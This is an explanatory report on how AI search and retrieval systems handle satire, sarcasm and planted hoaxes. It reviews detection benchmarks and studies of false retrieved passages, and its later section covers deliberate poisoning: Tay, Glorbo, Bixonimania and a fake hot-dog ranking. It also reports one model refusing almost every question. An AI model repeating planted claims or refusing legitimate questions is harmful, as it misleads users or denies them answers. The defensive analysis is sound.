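
The glue comment dates from about 2013, within the period SARC covers. It had no "/s", so SARC's rules would have labelled it sincere, or excluded it if its author had never used the mark.

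### From fine-tuned classifiers to current models

For a while, small classifiers trained to detect sarcasm did better than much larger models that were only prompted. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds on six datasets. On the first three, RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset, had an average F1 score of 71.3. The best prompted model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 65.0 without examples and 69.7 with two.

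GPT-4 Turbo was closer to RoBERTa than these averages suggest. Given two examples, it was right more often than RoBERTa on one set of comments from online debates (73.3% against 70.1%) and less often on another (74.5% against 80.7%). On iSarcasmEval, where writers labelled their own texts, both scored about 79%. But only one in seven of those texts is sarcastic, so a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would have scored about 86%.

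Smaller prompted models did much worse on iSarcasmEval. Llama 3 8B found all the sarcasm by calling nearly everything sarcastic, so its precision was only 12.8%. Even GPT-4 Turbo, with two examples, had a precision of only 37%. All three models that Zhang and colleagues examined closely classed "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" as sarcastic, although its label is "non-sarcastic". Many readers would probably agree with the models, so some apparent errors may be faults in the labels.

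*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify the type of sarcasm in a line of dialogue. It sorted 690 lines into seven types, including polite, raging and deadpan, plus an eighth category for lines that were not sarcastic. The most accurate combination, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt to reason step by step, chose the right category 57% of the time. It identified 91% of the non-sarcastic lines but only 33% of the deadpan ones. Several models also chose "deadpan" when uncertain, even for lines that were not sarcastic.

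Another prompt had the model compare the emotion of the situation with the emotion of the line. Claude's score on deadpan lines rose to 50%, but its score on sincere lines fell to 66% because it labeled about a third of them sarcastic. That is too many false alarms for a search system that processes mostly sincere text.

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, divided the judgement into steps. Their method, WM-SAR, sends a text to several copies of GPT-4.1-mini, each with its own task. For "So many useless classes, great to be a student", it would work roughly as follows, with invented numbers:

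1. One copy scores how positive the words are if taken literally, on a scale from −1 to 1. Here the score might be 0.6.
2. Another imagines a situation in which someone might say this, such as a student complaining to a friend.
3. A third scores how people would normally feel about that situation, perhaps −0.5.
4. The program subtracts the third step's score from the first step's, which gives 1.1. A large gap between scores of opposite sign suggests sarcasm.
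5. Because exaggeration and lies can produce the same gap, another copy scores how well the remark fits a sarcastic intention, from 0 to 1.
6. A simple formula, fitted to labelled examples, turns these numbers into a probability.

WM-SAR was right 75.0% of the time on average across three datasets, compared with 73.1% for GPT-4.1-mini with a single plain prompt and 71.8% for a fine-tuned BERT. The gain over the plain prompt is small, given that WM-SAR calls the model four times instead of once. WM-SAR's main advantage may be that someone investigating an error can see which step went wrong.

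The most impressive results come from ContentBench, which Haman (2026) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* It contains 1,000 invented posts about academic research. Half are sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had failed to recognise as sarcasm. Of the 59 inexpensive models tested, several Gemini models and Llama 4 Maverick recognised all 500 sarcastic posts, and GPT-5 Mini recognised 99%. Gemini 2.5 Flash could have labelled 50,000 posts for about $5. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that can run on an ordinary computer, recognised only 4% of the sarcastic posts.

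These scores are a best case. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those that these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all labelled the same way, which removed the ambiguous ones. The sarcasm is all of one kind, lavish praise for weak research. One post uses the phrase "deeply impressed" about a gain of 0.8 points on a 100-point test. The difference in material probably explains much of the gap between 99% here and about 75% on real posts.

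Satire is harder to detect in isolated sentences. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from Romanian news and satire sites, with parts translated into English, German, French or Italian. The researchers replaced the names of people, places and organisations with general tags so that models could not rely on them. GPT-5 mini scored 69.5 and Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model, scored 68.1 on an F1 measure averaged over satirical and factual sentences. Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score to 77.5. Older open models scored between 37 and 55, partly because they didn't always answer in the required format. The mixed languages make this an unusual test, but a search system may have to judge similarly short passages without names.

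Fine-tuning is therefore still worth considering, although a small classifier no longer clearly outperforms a good prompted model. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better than the inexpensive ones in these tests, but an operator that checks every retrieved passage may be unable to afford them.

### Why deadpan advice is hard

The glue comment has almost none of the cues these detectors use. It recommends a quantity, specifies non-toxic glue and gives a reason, just as a sincere cooking tip would. It has no exaggerated praise, no "obviously" and no closing punchline. It also isn't sarcasm in the strict sense, because its author was not saying the opposite of what they meant. A detector trained on remarks like "great to be a student" has learned to recognize a different kind of joke.

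Satire usually has a target, so another way to detect it is to look for one. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026) describes a test in which models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, read articles from The Onion and the Australian satirical site The Betoota Advocate and have to identify the real event, person or phenomenon that each article mocks. A model might reasonably answer that the rock story mocks news reports about nutrition, but the glue comment has no obvious target.

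Readers can recognize the comment as a joke because they know that people don't eat glue. Smădu and colleagues cite an earlier argument that detecting satire depends more on common-sense reasoning than on classifying texts, and this applies even more strongly here. Large language models have the necessary knowledge, which is their main advantage over a detector that counts words. But a model prompted only to judge whether the tone is sarcastic may not use that knowledge. WM-SAR could also miss the comment, because it compares how people feel about a situation and does not check facts.

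Knowledge of the world is also an imperfect test for jokes. Plenty of sincere kitchen advice sounds odd, such as putting salt in coffee, and people sincerely recommend dangerous things, as the Reddit posts about heroin and kratom showed. When a system is about to give advice, the safety of the advice matters more than whether the author was joking. Asking a model "Would this be safe to eat?" should catch the glue comment more reliably than asking "Is this sarcastic?", and it would also catch the same advice given sincerely.

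### How well people do

People miss jokes too, especially without context. Khodak and colleagues showed five people 100 pairs of Reddit replies, each pair responding to the same comment, and asked which reply was sarcastic. The participants, who could read the whole conversation, chose correctly 81.6% of the time on average. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the replies scored 75.8%, and guessing would have scored 50%.

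A majority vote of the five was right 92% of the time, which suggests that they often made different mistakes. On comments about politics, a subject all five knew well, the vote raised accuracy only from 83% to 85%. Choosing between two replies, one of which must be sarcastic, is easier than judging a single comment, so the figure of 81.6% probably overestimates how well one person would recognise sarcasm in a forum.

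Deadpan sarcasm is hard for people too. In *Sarc7*, an extra annotator agreed with the original four on 95% of the sincere lines but only 55% of the deadpan ones. Some of those disagreements were probably about the type of sarcasm, so the annotator probably recognized more than 55% of the deadpan lines as sarcastic. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91% on the same sincere lines and 33% on the same deadpan ones.

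Readers' expectations also affect whether they recognize satire. Rubin and colleagues cite research on The Colbert Report, an American television show whose host played a conservative commentator. Conservative viewers tended to think he meant what he said, while liberal viewers tended to see the satire. Labels from outside readers therefore depend partly on who those readers are, and a detector that matches the labels perfectly can still be wrong about what the author meant.

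### Rare jokes and false alarms

If jokes are rare, most of the texts a detector flags will be sincere, as in filtering training data. Suppose a search system checks 10,000 passages, of which 100 are satire, with a detector that has 90% recall and wrongly flags 5% of sincere passages. The detector flags 90 of the satirical passages and 495 of the 9,900 sincere ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged passages are satire (its precision).

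The next table shows the same detector with different amounts of satire.

| Satirical passages in 10,000 | Satire caught | Sincere passages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Many published tests resemble the bottom row because half of their texts are jokes. In the test by Rubin and colleagues, the detector had 90% precision and 84% recall, which implies that it flagged about 9% of the real news as satire. If only one article in 100 were satirical, the detector's precision would fall to about 8%.

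Automatic removal is hard to justify at a precision of 15%. It would remove 90 of the 100 satirical passages, but also 495 sincere ones. Users might not notice if many other pages answered their questions, but sometimes the detector would remove the only useful one. Some of the sincere passages removed would probably be by serious writers who use humour.

Removal can also be unfair to satirists. *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019) describes how social media platforms flagged legitimate satire while trying to limit misinformation. Facebook responded by adding a separate "Satire" label for known satirical publications and anything a reasonable person would understand as irony or humour with a social message.

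A stricter detector wrongly removes less sincere text but misses more jokes. In the example, nine in ten removals would be correct only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one sincere passage in 1,000. The network that McHardy and colleagues trained was stricter still, wrongly flagging fewer than one real article in 5,000. But it missed half the satire, and these results held only for publishers in its training data.

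An uncertain detector is more useful for warning the model that writes the answer than for removing passages automatically, because the model can still compare a flagged passage with others. But about five in six warnings in the example would be wrong, so a model that discarded every flagged passage would do the same damage as automatic removal. A warning that includes the detector's estimated probability, and the publisher's name if known, is more informative than a bare "satire" tag.

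The operator can also run the detector where jokes are more common. If a search on an odd question finds only a few pages, perhaps half of them are jokes, and the same detector would be right 95% of the time. This assumes that its error rate is the same on such pages, which the operator would have to test. Removal without human review is best kept for pages that match the text of a known satirical article, since that check doesn't depend on judging tone.

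## Get a model to discount a joke it has retrieved

A model may recognise a joke when asked about it but still treat the joke as evidence when answering a different question. Detecting sarcasm in a retrieved passage therefore improves an answer only if the model then uses the passage differently.

The strongest recent models are very good at explaining satire on request. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, GPT-5.6 Sol explained 100 articles from The Betoota Advocate. Another model graded the explanations, which averaged 4.98 out of 5 for describing how the satire worked and 4.48 for identifying the real target. Four small open models averaged only about 2 for the target. They often restated an article's invented people and events as fact, even though the question asked what the article was satirising. Making them work in steps, from what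 the text claims on the surface to what its author believes, improved their explanations but helped them much less with finding the target.

That study did not test whether a model would ignore the same article when answering a question about a topic such as diet. Other evidence suggests that a model's stated judgements can differ from its behaviour. Wan and colleagues asked models from 2023 to rate how convincing passages were, and found little correlation between the ratings and which passages swayed the models' answers. Schuster and colleagues found a closer match in newer open models. When asked directly which kind of source was more credible, models chose the kind they favoured in their answers in 139 of 195 comparisons, and their preference was stronger than in those answers. In 38 comparisons they chose the opposite kind. *When Helpfulness Backfires* describes a related failure in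 medicine, where models went along with illogical requests although they knew enough to see that the result would be false.

### Sarcastic passages in a question-answering test

The most direct experiment used models that are now old. In *Emotional RAG LLMs*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024) started with Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions with answers in Wikipedia. They retrieved Wikipedia passages for each question and had five language models rewrite them with subtle sarcasm. Some passages kept the facts. For others, a model first changed details, including the answer if the passage contained it, and then added the sarcasm.

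Each tested model received a question with ten passages, and the researchers compared four mixtures:

- the original Wikipedia passages
- the same passages rewritten sarcastically, with the facts intact
- a mixture with a false sarcastic passage directly before each of the first two correct ones, and accurate sarcasm in place of some passages that lacked the answer
- whatever a search returned after the researchers had added the false sarcastic passages to the collection.

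The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly with an ordinary prompt.

| Model | Original passages | False sarcasm placed first | False sarcasm found by search | Accurate sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 41.6 | 45.4 |
| Llama2-70B | 50.9 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-8B | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Mistral-Large | 46.4 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 47.0 |

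Factually accurate sarcastic passages lowered Llama2-70B's score by two points and left the other three models' scores about the same. Sarcastic passages containing false facts lowered scores by 2.5 to 5.9 points when placed first. The models could evidently extract a fact from a sarcastic passage, but the sarcasm did not stop them from using a false one.

The experiment can't show whether sarcasm made the models discount the false passages at all, because none of the mixtures contained false passages in a plain tone, which might have done as much damage or more. The false passages were also unusual as jokes. When someone is sarcastic about the weather, the listener can recover the truth by reversing the words, but a wrong date in a mocking tone doesn't reveal the right one. The passages were closer to misinformation in a mocking tone than to an article in The Onion.

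The order of the passages made a large difference. When the false sarcastic passages came after the correct ones instead of before, Llama2-7B scored 45.5%, almost the same as with the original passages. An operator could therefore put the most reliable pages first, although this doesn't help when the joke is the only matching page.

Sarcastic passages also ranked surprisingly high in the search itself. They made up 4.5% of the enlarged collection but were the top result in 9.7% to 16.2% of searches, depending on the search model. All of them were machine-written, so something other than the sarcasm may have raised their ranking.

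### A prompt, tags and neutral rewriting

Reichman and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was a prompt that told the model to consider the intent behind each passage as well as its literal meaning. The second was a tag on each passage stating whether it was sarcastic. The third used a version of Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the purpose, to rewrite every passage in a neutral tone before the answering model received it. The next table shows the results for the hardest mixture, with false sarcasm placed first.

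| Model | Ordinary prompt | Intent prompt and tags | Intent prompt, tags and neutral rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41.4 | 48.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama2-70B | 45.0 | 42.7 | 47.2 |
| Mistral-8B | 40.4 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| Mistral-Large | 43.9 | 44.4 | 43.4 |

In the paper's results, the intent prompt did not help every model, although the text describes it as a gain for both families at every size. With the prompt and tags, Llama2-70B did worse on all four mixtures, by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The average gain for the Llama models came entirely from the 7B version. The Mistral models never gained more than 1.2 points, and Mistral-Large did slightly worse on accurate sarcasm.

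The researchers tested the parts of the first two remedies separately, but only on Llama2-7B. On the hardest mixture, the prompt alone raised the model's score from 41.4% to 45.8%, and the tags alone raised it to 43.8%. The model scored 48.0% when the tag came after the passage and 45.8% when it came before.

The table's scores for the intent prompt come from runs with perfect tags, which the researchers could supply because they knew which passages were sarcastic. Tags from their classifier, which was right about 97% of the time on these passages, gave nearly identical scores. Even with every sarcastic passage correctly tagged, three of the four models did clearly worse than they had with the original passages. A better sarcasm detector would not have helped those three, because they made little use of the tags.

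The tags also came with no instructions for handling a sarcastic passage. The label "sarcastic" was ambiguous in this test because some sarcastic passages were accurate and others were false. A more specific label, such as "from a satirical newspaper, events invented", might work better, but the experiment did not include one.

### Why neutral rewriting can make a joke more believable

Rewriting passages in a neutral tone worked best for the Llama models when the sarcastic passages were factually accurate. It raised Llama2-7B's score from 45.4% to 50.7% and Llama2-70B's from 48.9% to 52.3%, while both Mistral models' scores fell by about a percentage point. The Llama gains make sense if the passage contains a true fact and the sarcasm only makes it harder for the model to use.

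In one of the researchers' examples, a Reddit user had written a mock defence of "Glorious Best Buy", the American electronics chain, protesting that a computer was "only $1999.99". The rewriting model turned this into a plain statement that the price of "the Glorious Best Buy computer" was $1999.99. The rewrite lost the complaint about the price, and it reads as if "Glorious" were part of the product's name.

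Neutral rewriting also removes the warning signs from a passage with a false claim. It would probably cut the comic touches from the rock article but keep the geologists, the minerals and the daily dose. The answering model would then have even less to indicate that the advice is false. Rewriting would change almost nothing in the glue comment, which already sounds like a neutral cooking tip.

The follow-up by Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Reading with Intent*, supports this concern. It kept the two Llama models and replaced the Mistral models with two Qwen2 models. Compared with the intent prompt and tags alone, neutral rewriting raised average accuracy by 2.8 points when the sarcasm was accurate, but changed it by less than half a point when some of the sarcasm was false.

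That small average includes losses for three of the four models, which did 0.6 to 1.6 points worse after rewriting when a search chose the passages. Llama2-70B gained 3.9 points, which offset those losses, but it was also the model the intent prompt had harmed, so part of its gain was a recovery. The researchers concluded that rewriting removes a signal that models occasionally use to judge whether a passage is trustworthy.

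Neutral rewriting therefore suits sincere but emotional text, such as an angry product review. An operator who uses it on web pages in general should first run any satire detector on the original text, then include the result and the publisher's name with the rewritten version.

### Misleading Reddit posts

If models make so little use of tone, they need another basis for rejecting a false passage, possibly a conflict with what they learned in training.

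*Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called RAGuard. It contains 2,648 statements by US presidential candidates, all rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and a model has to say whether each statement is true or false. The retrieved passages come from 16,331 Reddit posts. Every prompt warned that the passages might be irrelevant or factually wrong.

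All eight models did worse with the posts than without them, even with a general warning that the context might be wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate without posts, fell from 74.5% to 70.1% with one retrieved post and to 68.6% with five. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from 70.0% to 57.8% with five posts, although OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini lost less than a percentage point.

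When the researchers supplied only misleading posts, every model scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing. This result means less than it seems to, because they had classed a post as misleading if it led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict, and so had selected posts that fool a language model. The results with ordinary retrieval are a better guide, but they also come from an unfavourable case, because the search covered only Reddit posts. Some models may also have seen PolitiFact's verdicts in training, which would have raised the scores they got when given no posts.

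RAGuard is about political argument, and its posts mostly mislead through framing or omission rather than jokes, but its examples of errors are still relevant. In one, a model took a Reddit user's opinion for a fact. In another, it failed to notice that a post and a statement referred to different years. On a sample of 64 statements, two people with little knowledge of politics were more accurate when they could read the posts, while two experts were about as accurate with them as without. Four people are too few for a firm comparison, but their results suggest the posts contained useful information for a reader who could tell opinion from fact.

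Zeng and colleagues also tried an existing safeguard, Corrective RAG, which scores each passage for relevance and searches the web when the scores are inconclusive. Llama 2 scored 50.6% without any passages and 37.2% with this system. They blame the extra web pages, which often added more noise. Scoring relevance would also do little against jokes, because they are often highly relevant to the question.

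### Medical falsehoods in hospital notes and on Reddit

The apparent source of a claim may affect a model more than its tone does. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models on medical falsehoods, in a study that The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three kinds of text they used: real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that doctors had inserted; 140 health myths from public forums; and invented case descriptions. The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated.

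HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that the models accepted the false claim in 31.7% of 158,000 basic prompts. The rate was 46.1% for hospital notes and 8.9% for social media posts. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the falsehoods, while several other models, including the small open model Gemma-3-4B, accepted more than 60%.

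In Mount Sinai's announcement *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, a senior author of the study, concluded that these models' responses depend more on how a claim is written than on whether it is correct. (The announcement describes nine models and over a million prompts, while accounts of the journal article give 20 models and 3.4 million.) The comparison between hospital notes and social media does not fully support Klang's conclusion, because the two sets contained different claims. The social media posts contained common myths, including one about putting garlic in the rectum, and the models were probably trained on many pages debunking them. The false recommendations in the notes were new and sounded like ordinary care. One was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, which could be dangerous if they did so instead of going to hospital. To isolate the effect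 of the format, the researchers would have had to put the same falsehood in both.

The study's tests of wording are cleaner because they presented the same claims with different justifications. Acceptance rose from 31.7% to 34.6% when the prompt said that an expert had confirmed the claim, according to Medical Brief. It fell to 11.9% when the prompt said that many people believed the claim. An expert's endorsement made the models slightly more likely to accept a claim, but the effect was far smaller than the gap between hospital notes and Reddit would suggest.

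The models were most sceptical of strange claims on forums, the kind of text that most looks like a joke. If models treat satire as they treated the falsehoods in this study, they are more likely to accept a deadpan article that imitates serious reporting than a forum comment. Their suspicion of forums would help them discount the glue comment only if the system told them that the comment came from a forum.

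### A procedure for answering from retrieved pages

The evidence supports a sequence of four steps, although these studies did not test them together:

1. Check the claim against what the model knows without the retrieved pages.
2. Weigh the source.
3. Name the source in the answer.
4. Decline to repeat the claim if it fails the first two steps.

The system checks the claim first because dangerous advice is dangerous whoever published it. RAGuard suggests a way to do this. Putting a warning in the prompt with the posts failed, but the same models were more accurate before they saw any posts. A system can therefore ask the model the question without the retrieved pages, then compare that answer with the one written from the pages. If they contradict each other, the system looks for better evidence before showing an answer. It shouldn't simply prefer the first answer, because the pages may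 contain news that the model has never seen. Advice about food, medicine or electricity still needs a separate safety check.

This check will miss some errors. Even GPT-4o, when told to look for false medical claims, accepted about one in ten of them. The check also doesn't work when the subject is too obscure for the model to know anything about it. For example, a model that has never read about the roundabouts of Cwmbran has nothing to compare with an invented record for them.

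The model needs the publisher's name with every passage to weigh the source, and the system should remove duplicates. Schuster and colleagues gave models a government record and a conflicting record from two social media users. All 13 models switched to favouring the users' record when it appeared twice, once under each name, but kept to the government record when the users' record appeared once with both names above it. A system that finds the same joke on five sites should therefore show the model one copy with a list of the five sites.

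Instructions help less than further training. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of each source and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases did not restore the models' original preferences between sources. Further training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition in Gemma-3-4B by up to 79% and kept at least 72% of the model's original preference. The conflicting claims in these tests were equally plausible, so the results may differ for absurd claims.

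The third step, naming the source, protects the reader when the first two have failed. The case for it rests on past errors, because these studies measured what models concluded, not what readers understood. For example, the Overview credited the joke's invented geologists, and Gemini failed to identify a comedy segment as comedy. An answer should therefore name the publisher rather than an expert quoted in the text, and describe what kind of publisher it is, as in "according to The Onion, a satirical newspaper".

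Models seldom take the fourth step, declining to answer, unprompted. Schuster and colleagues repeated their test with "Can't be answered" as a third option, which was the sensible choice when two equally plausible records conflicted and neither had a source. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only one, Qwen2.5 32B, gave it more than half. It is therefore safer to make declining a fixed rule in the system, like the rule against summaries in data voids, than to leave the decision to the model.

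Declining to answer can also make a system look better than it is. In the medical study, a model called MediPhi accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. An operator who counts how often a system repeats jokes should also count the sincere questions it leaves unanswered.

The table applies the procedure to four earlier cases.

| Retrieved claim | What the model probably knows | Source | Suitable response |
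|---|---|---|---|
| People should eat a small rock every day | Rocks are not food | Copy of an Onion article on a company's site | Answer "none" and explain that the advice comes from satire |
| Glue keeps cheese on pizza | People should not eat glue | Anonymous Reddit comment | Leave it out and use a cooking site |
| Heroin is a good treatment for chronic pain | Heroin is addictive and can kill | Anonymous Reddit testimonial | Use medical sources only, or decline |
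| Cwmbran holds a record for roundabouts | Nothing | Driving-lesson website | Leave it out, or attribute it to the website and add that Guinness has not confirmed it |

The first three claims fail at the first step, so the system doesn't need to determine whether the author was joking. The roundabout claim is harder to discount because it is harmless, plausible and on a serious website.

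## Respond to people who plant jokes on purpose

Fucksmith wrote the glue comment for other Reddit users, but some people now write false or absurd text hoping that an AI system will repeat it. They are harder to guard against than satirists because they can watch how a system responds and revise the text until the system repeats it.

A joke's wording rarely shows whether someone planted it, so its history is a better guide. A planted joke is newer than the kind of system it targets, often answers a question almost nobody had asked, and may appear on several pages within days. Protesters and testers usually take credit afterwards because their work achieves little without publicity, while people who plant text for profit keep quiet.

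| Main motive | Example | What the authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | Twitter users' attack on Tay, 2016 | To make a chatbot post something outrageous |
| Protest | Glorbo, 2023; r/poisonAI, 2026 | To embarrass those who feed people's posts to machines |
| Testing | Bixonimania, 2024; the hot-dog article, 2026 | To find out what AI systems accept, and tell the public |
| Profit | Companies that rank their own products first | Customers |

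People who plant jokes often have mixed motives, and those behind Glorbo were clearly enjoying themselves. An operator can decide whether to repeat a claim without knowing the motive, because a false report of a death is just as false from a protester as from a prankster. The motive matters later, when the operator decides whether to penalise the author or treat the episode as a bug report.

### Tay, Glorbo and trolls who give feedback

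Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016. The chatbot imitated a young American woman and was supposed to learn from its conversations. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Some of the worst posts were users' own words, which Tay would repeat on request, but it also produced offensive replies without such a request. Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised two days after the launch and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

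A gentler prank began in July 2023, when World of Warcraft players on Reddit noticed that a gaming news site seemed to be turning their discussions into articles automatically. One player posted excitedly about the arrival of Glorbo, a made-up feature, and others joined in with invented details. The site published an article about the players' excitement. It even quoted the original poster's wish that a news website run by bots would write about Glorbo, although that wish revealed the purpose of the post.

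Filtering by author can help when the same people keep coming back. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots that learn from the feedback of both helpful users and trolls. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, tests whether a model can still learn to tell safe language from toxic language when trolls supply some of the examples. The researchers compared filters that judge each example separately with filters that also consider the user's other submissions. Those other submissions are useful because one mislabeled message could be an accident, but someone who marks a dozen insults as harmless is probably doing it on purpose. The filters that considered them worked best in a variety of settings, and conversations from a deployed chatbot gave similar results.

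An operator of a search system could likewise keep a record of hoaxes from each account or website and place less trust in those that post them repeatedly. This doesn't help with new accounts or websites, which have no record, or with a researcher who has a spotless record but may plant a single hoax as an experiment.

### Bixonimania

Bixonimania is a skin condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, made up with her team in early 2024. It supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids and results from blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said she wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into a language model.

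The team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online before peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university is fictional. The April preprint was *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), and the May one was *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024). Accounts of the experiment tend to merge the two preprints, but their cues differ.

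| Part of the paper | April preprint | May preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Title | No plain cue | "r-BS design" |
| Abstract | Wrong wavelengths for blue light | Wrong wavelengths, and skin types "Q and Z" |
| Methods | "fictional individuals" | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Results | "this entire paper is made up" | "made-up individuals" again |
| Discussion and conclusions | The disease's "fictional nature" | No plain cue |
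| Funding | A Sideshow Bob foundation for "advanced trickery" | The same foundation |
| Thanks | Starfleet Academy, for a laboratory on the USS Enterprise | Two characters from the comedy series Silicon Valley |

Anyone who read either paper through would have noticed that the disease is invented, but neither abstract states this plainly, and hurried readers often see only the abstract. Spotting the clues there requires specialist knowledge: that the stated range of 500 to 700 nanometres runs from green light to red, and that dermatologists number the Fitzpatrick skin types from I to VI. A search system that cuts papers into passages could easily pass on an abstract without the mention of Starfleet Academy.

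The disease soon appeared in chatbots' answers. Smithsonian magazine, citing an investigation in Nature, reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named bixonimania, and others were about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

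Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that a chatbot, when given only symptoms, would first suggest conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A thread that spread in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease, but that number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives in a day.

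Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, and points to Common Crawl as the way the text got into the models. But the dates suggest that at least some of the early answers came from web search. The first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April, so a company would have had very little time to collect the text, train a model on it and release the model by the end of April. Copilot also searches the web before it answers.

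The hoax fooled people too. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a survey of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the problem and cited the May preprint. According to Osmanovic Thunström, chatbots then treated the disease as better established because the survey had appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. The rock article had similarly gained respectability from a geological software company's website.

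Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), says that the article contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, bixonimania, and that the editors no longer trust the accuracy or origin of the work. The three dermatologists disagreed with the decision. They have a point, because bixonimania takes up one sentence of the article and the patient data do not depend on it. But an author who had opened the cited preprint would be very unlikely to write that sentence, so the editors had reason to question the rest of the article.

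### The hot-dog champion

Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation, told the BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain that companies were influencing AI answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. To test this, Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, based on an invented championship in South Dakota. The other contestants were imaginary people and real journalists who had agreed to take part.

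Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within a day, but Anthropic's Claude was not. This favours Claude, but one hoax is weak evidence of how often a system would resist others. Claude may have recognised the joke or just not relied on the page.

Germain had picked a data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's search statistics for the subject showed a flat line, so one page had almost no competition. Germain also made up a ranking of the best hula-hooping traffic police. When the host of Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for it during their interview, an AI Overview praised an invented sergeant in Portland for directing traffic with hoops.

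Germain wrote in his BBC article that the chatbots sometimes noted that the hot-dog page might be a joke. After he added a statement that it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. This was an informal observation, and answers vary from one attempt to the next, but it suggests that the systems detected a real sign of humour and then gave it less weight because the page denied being satire.

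Katie Notopoulos, the journalist who had eaten the glue pizza, tried to take the title from Germain with an article about a later contest, but the AI system she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain said in Scientific American that this was because more pages contained his claim by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated it to say that it was false. If so, reporting on the hoax had strengthened it, as news coverage had done with the glue advice.

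Germain chose a silly subject, hot dogs, to draw attention to more serious manipulation. He found AI answers that drew on a fake study a company had published about its medical product, and others that used sponsored articles for financial advice. He also cited a study in which roughly 44% of ChatGPT's answers to questions about the "best" product cited a company blog that ranked the company's own product first. This advertising exploits the same weakness as the jokes, but it is more dangerous because people ask which retirement account to choose far more often than they ask about journalists eating hot dogs.

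### The president and the rabies

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes short answers above the search results, reported that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. In the story, Vice President JD Vance had supposedly died of it too, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, was a source of unconventional treatments.

A screenshot shows the question as "when did trump die of rabies", which presupposes the death. DuckDuckGo acknowledged the error, so the case does not depend on the screenshot. The company said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*.

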